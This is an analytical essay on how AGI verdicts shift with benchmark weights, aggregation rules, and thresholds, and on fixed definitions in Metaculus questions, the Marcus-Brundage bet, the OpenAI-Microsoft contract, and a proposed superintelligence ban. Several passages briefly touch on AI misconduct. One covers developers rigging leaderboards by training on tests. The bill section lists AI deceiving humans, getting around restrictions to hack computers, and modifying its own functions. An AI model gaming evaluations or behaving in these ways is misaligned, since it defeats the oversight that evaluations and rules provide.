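Anyone who wants a different verdict from a battery can change the tests, their weights, the thresholds, the reference class, the aggregation rule or the version of a test. Two hypothetical systems show how much some of these changes matter. System A scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, say long-term memory, while System B scores 90% in all ten.

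| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 90% | 90% |
| Mean, A's missing domain weighted at 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Minimum | 0% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 90% |
| At least eight of ten domains at 95% or more | Pass | Fail |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. In the second row, the other nine domains share the remaining 70% of the weight equally.

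Whether A is level with B, far behind it or ahead of it depends only on the rule. The last row shows the kind of rule that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage used in a bet. That rule is very sensitive to its threshold, because B would pass in all ten domains if the requirement fell from 95% to 90%.

A designer can make a change of weight this large just by drawing the domains differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three domains, which gives memory 30% of the total. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one of ten faculties. Merging Hendrycks and colleagues' three memory domains into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%.

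Explicit weights leave even more room to change the verdict. Someone who kept every domain's weight at 5% or more, half its present level, and distributed the other 50% freely could give GPT-5 any score from 28.5%, with all the spare weight on memory storage, to 78.5%, with all of it on mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth.

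Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated their scores with stricter averages. Fourati objects that an ordinary mean is *compensatory*, so that excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. The generalised mean controls this with a single number, p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary mean. As p falls, weak domains matter more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p approaches −∞. Fourati would report the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

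| Model | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's total as 58%, where the current text of *A Definition of AGI* has 57%.)

GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, equivalent to a score of 0.0001%. Replacing them with 1% would be just as easy to defend and would give a geometric mean of about 39%. The stricter measure therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another that most readers would never notice.

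The same sensitivity affects the measurement of progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary mean would rise only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would increase from 16% to about 55%.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things on different scales, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since passed 95%. The argument about compensation is better, but strict averages can also mislead. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five areas of general knowledge and zero in culture, so its geometric mean for general knowledge is 6%, which is far too low for what it knew.

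### How far can rankings move?

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in leaderboards that combine many tests to rank AI models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a leaderboard as an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. Some leaderboards average the scores, while others use only each test's rankings, usually by counting how often each model beats the others.

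The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on which other candidates are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, in which a model earns a win each time it beats another model on a test. The first two models tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model joins, every test still ranks the original three in the same order as before. But the second model beats the newcomer on all nine tests and the first beats it on only six, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16.

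Averages avoid this problem but are sensitive to weights. Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers in a test with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that test closer together without changing their expected order, so the test has less influence on the average. They then searched for the combination of changes that would disturb the overall ranking most. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, which had six very different tests, they could reverse the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, whose nine language tests are much more alike, they could reverse only 11%.

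Across the leaderboards that used averages, the possible disruption rose with how much the tests disagreed (a correlation of 0.96). This is a problem for batteries, because tests of different abilities are likely to disagree. But these are worst cases, which Zhang and Hardt found by allowing a test to lose almost all its influence. When at least half of each answer key had to stay intact, they could reverse only 13% of pairs on OpenLLM.

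Some rankings barely change when the scoring method does. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the average of nine measures, then dropped each measure in turn, rebalanced the weights and tried a median instead of a mean. The top three models stayed the same throughout, and no change reversed the order of more than one of the 78 pairs of models. Arrow's theorem also applies only if the tests could produce any combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses later work by the economist Amartya Sen to give a condition under which simple majority voting among the tests produces a consistent order.

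The aggregation rule also affects how easy a battery is to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to bring it to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tests, the median was 13 tests under an ordinary mean and 22 when the leaderboard ranked models by wins. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. Counting wins makes gaming harder because a large margin on one test is worth no more than a narrow one, so a developer can't offset many losses with a few very high scores.

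The rule hardest to game in this study is therefore the one a newcomer can upset in Zhang and Hardt's example. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on one test doesn't change scores on the others, so their figures are too high if practice carries over.

These results apply less directly to AGI than to leaderboards. A verdict on AGI compares a system with people, so a competitor's new model can't change it. But if the scores are percentiles, as in Burnell and colleagues' framework, adding or removing people can change them. A sample with more engineers would lower a system's percentile in reasoning even if its answers stayed the same.

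Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a system can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, their frequencies, a measure of success and a budget of resources, and proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict. If a battery's scores lie between 0% and 100%, however, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others can change the mean by at most one point, so a system that passes comfortably will still pass. A slight change to every task is a more serious danger, because a system might solve a set of problems in one wording and fail them in another that people would consider equivalent.

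### Domains instead of datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition specifies tasks, such as recalling the gist of a film, and is not a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Testers can use whatever tests are best at the time. Solving a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. If models memorise one set of questions, testers can write another without changing the definition.

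The alternative is to keep the datasets fixed and replace them when they become too easy. In January 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, by replacing three that the best models had largely mastered. VentureBeat reported that the leading model scored 11.5% on one of the new tests, CritPT, a set of 71 physics research problems. Replacing a test on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 11.5% lowers a ten-test average by almost eight points. The model is no worse than before, so anyone comparing its old and new totals needs to know that the index has changed.

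Artificial Analysis gave its new index a version number, but when testers change the questions within a domain, the domain keeps its name, so the change is easier to miss. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different people could arrive at different AGI scores, and say that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. A second grader who gave GPT-5 one extra percentage point on ten of the 47 abilities would score it at 67% instead of 57%.

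Graders also have to decide which tools to allow. Hendrycks and colleagues call looking things up in an external database a "capability contortion", a way of hiding poor memory behind another strength. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that a memory test no longer measures memory when the model has internet access.

Neither choice is obviously right. People use notebooks, but we don't usually let them bring one to a memory test. But it isn't clear why a database should count as a workaround when a model's written chain of reasoning does not. A strict rule against workarounds could also exclude a future system with separate memory and reasoning modules that together did everything a person can.

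Some discretion is necessary because tests contain mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes faults in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks. In one task, the grader required results for all 28 parts of another benchmark, but the instructions didn't mention this. In another, the checking program couldn't open files that a correct solution would produce. When the auditors removed faulty tasks and recalculated the scores, models moved in different directions. Even a justified correction can therefore help one company and hurt another. This is a reason to let somebody without a stake in the result choose which tasks to remove.

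### Would a fixed rule settle it?

Critics can fairly argue that a battery offers too many ways to reach the verdict one wants. They can also argue that a battery built on human psychology might test the wrong abilities. Psychologists derived the CHC domains from how abilities vary among people, and AI systems need not vary in the same way. Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities that people lack.

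Much of the freedom to change the verdict disappears if the designers publish the tests, weights, thresholds and aggregation rule in advance and keep to them. Nobody could put GPT-5 at 78.5% under the published weights. Critics could still dislike the rule, but they would have to say so before knowing whom it favoured. A fixed rule can't keep old questions useful, though. When publishers of IQ tests bring out a new version, they give it and the old one to the same people to learn how scores on one translate into scores on the other. AI testers could do the same by running several older models on both versions of a battery. If the replacement questions were secret, people would still have to trust whoever chose them.

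Designers can also check whether the choice of rule matters, as *FinTrace* did. The choice hardly matters for GPT-5, which would fail any reasonable test for AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. Its mean is far too low, its minimum is zero, and only two of its ten domains reach 95%. The rule matters for systems like A, which are excellent at almost everything but very bad at something.

The usual remedy for such systems is to require a minimum score in every domain, so that a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an especially strict version. The score for each family of abilities is the system's *worst* result on any set of tests in that family, and each level has a threshold for every family. The AGI level also requires sustained self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate milestone from AGI.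 Under the worst-result rule, adding tests can lower a score but never raise it, so expanding the battery cannot make it easier to pass.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also sets numerical minimums and proposes publishing at least one important threshold before each audit period. But it lets people in particular fields tighten thresholds over time. If they do so after seeing the results, the minimums won't prevent redefinition.

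Minimums also make errors more likely to change the verdict. Suppose a system has every ability, but each test has a 5% chance of failing it by accident. If the errors are independent, the system will pass all ten tests about 60% of the time. If it has to pass a separate test for each of the 47 abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, that falls to 9%. Testers can reduce the problem by repeating tests, but then they need a rule for how many attempts to allow.

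A more basic objection to minimums is that many people would fail them. A blind person would score close to zero in visual processing, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. The American patient Henry Molaison could hardly form any new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ remained above average. His profile was somewhat like system A's. Supporters of minimums can reply that he needed care for the rest of his life, the kind of impairment Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. They can also say that a definition of AGI should describe the typical range of human abilities, not decide which people are intelligent. That reply seems right, but it means that requiring a pass in every domain is a choice about what "AGI" should cover, not something we can infer from human intelligence.

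When a battery sets a minimum in every domain, the verdict on a jagged system depends on its weakest area. If system A's developer gave it a memory, the verdict would depend on how long the memory test required it to remember, whether it could keep notes and what score was enough. The other nine domains would still keep narrow systems from passing, but anyone who could change the memory test could change the verdict on system A.

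## How have fixed definitions fared in forecasts, bets, contracts and laws?

The simplest way to stop a definition from drifting is to write it down before the results are known. Forecasters, two bettors, two companies and two members of the US Congress have tried this for AGI or something close to it. Charity donations, billions of dollars and prison sentences have depended on the wording.

### Four conditions and one system

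In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about "weakly general" AI. On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), about 1,700 people have since forecast when a single system will meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
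2. score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" (what is too big?);
3. reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

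The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs behind one interface.

By early 2026, only the game seemed to be left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. This count is generous because it combines the results of three models, while the question requires one model to do everything. A newer model can presumably do what those three could, but someone would still have to test it on every task.

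Each of the three results is also open to dispute. OpenAI reported scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, a large and deliberately difficult set of schemas. Both scores are below the 90% mark, though current models very probably clear it. GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where the judges were undergraduates who mostly made small talk. Metaculus administrators had interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests put Winograd schemas to the programs. The undergraduates hardly fit that description. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had already identified this condition as the hardest of the four, because it is the only adversarial one. A judge could expose many commercial models by asking for something their developers forbid.

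The limit on SAT exams in the training data guards against narrow optimisation, but it makes the condition almost impossible to verify. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely disclose their training data. A company could exclude the exams, but it would have little reason to.

A lenient reader can therefore count three conditions as met, while a strict reader of the same wording might count only the Winograd schema condition. Metaculus administrators make the final decision, and the question was still open in March 2026.

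### Why did the forecast move later?

Over about a year in which AI improved quickly, the Metaculus forecasters moved their median estimate roughly two years later.

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 2029 |
| September 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | May 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | – | October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | April 2028 | – |

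A popular explanation is that the last unmet condition decides everything. Because one system must meet all four,

date of weakly general AI = latest of the four dates.

Once models can pass three of the tests, getting better at those three doesn't help meet the definition. At least one bettor reasoned this way on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that opened when the Metaculus median was still October 2025. The bettor chose "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement that the system be unified.

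The Atari condition also depends on someone running the test, since the question's full title requires a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Specialised programs explored all 24 rooms years ago, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra learned most of the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline, so a current model with suitable controls might well manage Montezuma's Revenge. But companies have little to gain from proving it on a game from 1984. Anyone who tried would also face an argument about whether a model that had read walkthroughs had learned the game from the screen.

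Some of the movement happened because time passed. In September 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 10 January 2026, and that day passed without a result. If they had removed that 25% and kept the rest of their forecast, the new median would be at the old forecast's 62.5% point (25 plus half of the remaining 75). If the probability were spread evenly between the old median, April 2027, and the old 75% point, May 2030, that would be about the end of October 2028. It would be somewhat earlier if the probability thins out with time, as it usually does. Forecasters who learned only that the event hadn't happened would therefore have moved their median to some time in 2028, and the actual median in March was April 2028.

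January 2026 passed without a result because the conditions had not been met, and the passage of time can explain most of what followed. Both could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI, although some probably did in 2025. Metaculus has a stronger question, about the first "general" AI system, that doesn't involve Atari. Its median also moved later, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to June 2033 in late October 2025.

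### A model car and a loophole

The stronger question also has four conditions. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and score well on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. It must also control a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people.

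The model car requirement may well hold up this question, as Montezuma's Revenge did the other one. An AI could do all the world's office work, which would change the economy enormously, and still not qualify because it couldn't assemble the car. In late October, Metaculus forecasters put a 50% probability on a date between October 2028 and June 2045. This wide range probably reflects uncertainty about robots as well as about intelligence.

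The MMLU condition has a different problem, because the question specifies a particular dataset and so makes its mistakes part of the definition. A system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. When Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the benchmark's virology questions in 2024, they found errors in 57% of them. Not every error makes the marked answer wrong, but a system that knew virology perfectly might still score less than 75% and fail the condition.

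On the weak question, the rule requiring a unified system may not exclude narrow ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines someone fine-tuning GPT-5 (training it further) on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would handle all of these tasks and could explain its answers, so it would count as unified. Yet fine-tuning on one task tends to make a network worse at dissimilar ones, so the winning system could be less general than the model it came from. The commenter admits that others may read unstated requirements into the question. That reading is reasonable, but excluding narrow systems would then depend on the administrators' sense of what the author meant.

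In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that the stronger question is too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

A personal list of tasks has at least produced a result. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, another prediction market, required one AI to do more than five listed tasks without much effort on prompts. In November 2025 the market's creator decided that this had happened. Bettors had some protection, because the creator had promised to keep less than 50 units of play money in the market and to share the relevant conversations with anyone who asked. The question was easier to settle because nobody else had to agree with the choice of tasks, but for the same reason other people can learn little about AGI from the decision.

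Forecasters who decide that a definition is poor can open a new question and leave the old one unchanged. Matthew Barnett did this in 2022 with the long, informed, adversarial Turing test, which he recommended as a clearer definition of AGI than an older one on Metaculus. This is a good way to revise a definition because earlier forecasts keep their meaning, but it lets newspapers quote whichever median suits their story. The medians for the weak and strong questions were nearly six years apart in October 2025.

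### Eight tasks out of ten

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that AI will be able to do eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. They published the tasks, which span three levels of difficulty, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
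| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because an AI that does every task on the first two levels has completed only six and still needs two from the third. One reader commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries go well beyond AGI and that Marcus probably got a good deal. Another thought the books and screenplays might be feasible.

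If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000). An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. But both men have promised to donate their share whatever happens, so the verdict affects only who chooses the charities and, to some extent, the men's reputations.

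The terms deal with two of the problems on Metaculus. First, a task counts if someone *could* have done it for a modest cost, even if nobody did. Marcus and Brundage put that cost at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task with no commercial value therefore can't delay the result, as Montezuma's Revenge might. Second, the terms rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, since people also learn to write screenplays before they write good ones. But the judges then have to estimate what was possible and decide how much tailoring is too much. Marcus and Brundage will choose the panel together and give it "broad discretion", including months to decide if necessary.

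The panel will need that discretion because the wording is uneven, and a single lucky success might count for some tasks. The tasks on novels and coding include the word "reliably", and the game task covers "almost any" new game, but the tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries only use plurals. Pulitzer winners also write bad books and keep their prizes, so if an AI wrote one superb novel and a hundred dull ones, the judges could reasonably decide either way.

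Marcus and Brundage have answered this complaint for the mathematics task, which originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage added a note that they described as softening or clarifying it. The AI would get 20 papers from different areas, whose proofs rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that it can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages (the number is still "TBA"). It must get all 20 right, which is a strict standard for reliability, since a system that handles each paper correctly 95% of the time would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

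These changes weaken the claim that the definition was fixed in advance, but both bettors accepted them, and each had reason to resist a change that favoured the other. Their opposing interests protect the bet better than careful wording would, but don't protect anyone else who uses the list, as became clear in the September 2026 argument about GPT-6 Astra.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus also wrote, in a comment on Astra that members of a physics forum quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that he would love to see whether the system could make progress on any of the ten tasks, and that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at one. It is doubtful that this holds for all ten. The tasks involving film plots and novels are not obviously beyond current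 models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though "almost any new video game" covers much more than small grids of coloured cells. The bet runs for another year, and the panel, not Marcus, will decide which tasks count.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifted the debate to the tasks in the bet. The dates weaken this accusation, since he published the bet ten months before that definition and so didn't invent harder tasks in response to Astra. But the two standards are very different. The definition describes a well-educated adult, while the bet includes writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, which very few adults could do. Somebody who has endorsed both can cite whichever one a new system fails.

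In their bet, Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes on the list would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they did not say that fewer would be evidence against it. Most people would fail the hardest tasks, so a system could be as general as a person and fail them too. Using the list to deny that Astra is AGI would reinterpret the bet by treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one.

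Marcus's lists have also become harder to pass. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet under which an AI that met three of five benchmarks would have counted as AGI. Four of the benchmarks also covered film, novels, code and mathematical proofs, and the fifth was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI that could handle the film, the novel and the proofs would have met the 2022 standard but would have only three of the eight successes that Brundage needs. Musk never took the bet, and the standard changed before any system had met either version, so nobody lost a result they had already earned.

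### The clause that OpenAI and Microsoft dropped

Far more money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its commercial licence covered only the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. According to a history of the clause on monkfrom.earth, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI would originally have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so OpenAI, which had a stake in the outcome, would have decided how much work counted as "most".

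In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial criterion for AGI the year before. OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum it owed its earliest investors. Accountants can measure profits in a way that nobody can measure generality, but a system's *ability* to generate profits is a projection that depends on prices, competitors and how long one waits. The criterion is also a very poor definition of AGI, because a company could make $100 billion from narrow products or lose money on a fully general system. It makes more sense as a contract term, since it roughly means that Microsoft keeps its rights until the early investors have had their return.

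On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

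This prevented OpenAI from deciding alone, though the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it. The announcement did not include the definition or the experts' names, so outsiders could not have predicted or checked the verdict. The companies also extended Microsoft's main rights beyond AGI, so less depended on the verdict. Even a neutral panel would have had to interpret a phrase like "most economically valuable work", or whatever wording the contract used by then, and billions of dollars would have depended on its interpretation.

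In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Two months later they removed the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

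The companies did not say why they gave up on the definition, beyond a general wish for flexibility and certainty. But a date has an obvious advantage, because OpenAI would have gained from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, whereas neither can argue about when 2030 ends. The timing also spared them a dispute in September, when, as Information Age reported, OpenAI said that the AGI era was here and experts disagreed. Microsoft's payments no longer depended on that question by then. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent the disagreement to the panel.

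### Any one of six traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Matching humans in this way is more or less what AGI means. Both Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the definition as covering systems that *exceed* human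 cognition. If a court had to apply the Act, the word "match" would decide whether it bans AGI or only something beyond it. A separate part of the definition covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

The summary also includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Under the Act, a company therefore could not defend such a model by pointing to how it performed with useful settings turned off. Two memory settings, for example, almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Companies could still dispute how much modification counts as easy.

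The Act's list of "precursor" traits covers more than its definition of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is breaking into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The Act would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

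This is a battery with the opposite rule to Metaculus', which requires a system to meet every condition. Under Metaculus' rule, the last condition met determines the date, so adding conditions can only delay it. Here any one trait is enough, so the first to appear determines the date and adding traits can only bring it forward. That suits a law intended to act before a disaster, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If testers had a 10% chance of wrongly finding each of the six traits in a harmless system, and the errors were independent, they would wrongly find at least one trait in about 47% of harmless systems (1 − 0.9⁶).

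Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Act would ban AI that already exists. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors' press release, where they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. A court that read "deception" literally would find it just as easily, because every program that passes a Turing test has deceived its judges. The sponsors might accept much of this, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until new safety rules are in place. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, so somebody would have to decide how much of a trait is enough for the ban to apply.

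Under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts. Because the bill carries criminal penalties, judges and juries would also have to interpret the traits, and according to Reason, reckless violations count as well as intentional ones. Congress could revise the list at any time by passing another law. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can change any part of it.

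In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. This would replace the six traits with a single criterion, but that criterion still needs a definition. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once and never defines it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, where the nearest trait depends on the words "automate" and "greatly accelerate". The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates it, but "automate" has no such qualifier, according to Reason.

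## Do many benchmarks measure many abilities or one?

A battery can reveal a profile of abilities only if its tests measure different things. If the same models score highest on every test, we learn little more from ten tests than from one good one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to all the scores. AI researchers have recently applied his methods to models and benchmarks instead of people and mental tests.

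### How one factor can explain many scores

The common-factor model divides each score into a part that all the tests share and a part that belongs to one test. If we measure scores in standard deviations above or below the average model, then

score on test i = (loading of test i × general factor) + specific part.

Each model has one value of the general factor. Each test has one loading, usually between 0 and 1, which measures how closely scores on the test follow that factor. The specific part of a score includes luck, abilities that only that test requires, and test-specific skill that developers can add by preparing a model for it.

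Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for a mathematics test, 0.8 for a reading test and 0.7 for a memory test. For a model whose general factor is 2, we would predict scores of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. If it scores −1 in memory, the specific part is −2.4, a serious weakness that nobody could predict from the general factor.

If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for mathematics and reading. The factor explains a share of the variation in each test equal to the square of its loading, which gives 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. That average describes differences between models, so it doesn't mean that any model has 65% of general intelligence.

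Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, called the first component. The share of variation it captures depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. When r is 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests but 51% for forty, so studies with few benchmarks tend to report higher shares.

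### What the scores show

The best-known early study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. One general factor explained 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it, as in the CHC theory of human abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

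Machines' scores may correlate more strongly across tests than people's do, partly because machines don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

Later studies also found one large factor, but their estimates of its size differ. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues in which the first component captured about 80% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a larger and more recent set that included visual puzzles and long computer tasks.

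| Study | Data | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |

The first component's share of the variation among models is lowest for the most varied benchmarks, though the number of tests may account for some of the difference. The share may also have fallen over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those of the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the last figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even unrelated tests could easily produce a first component above 50%.

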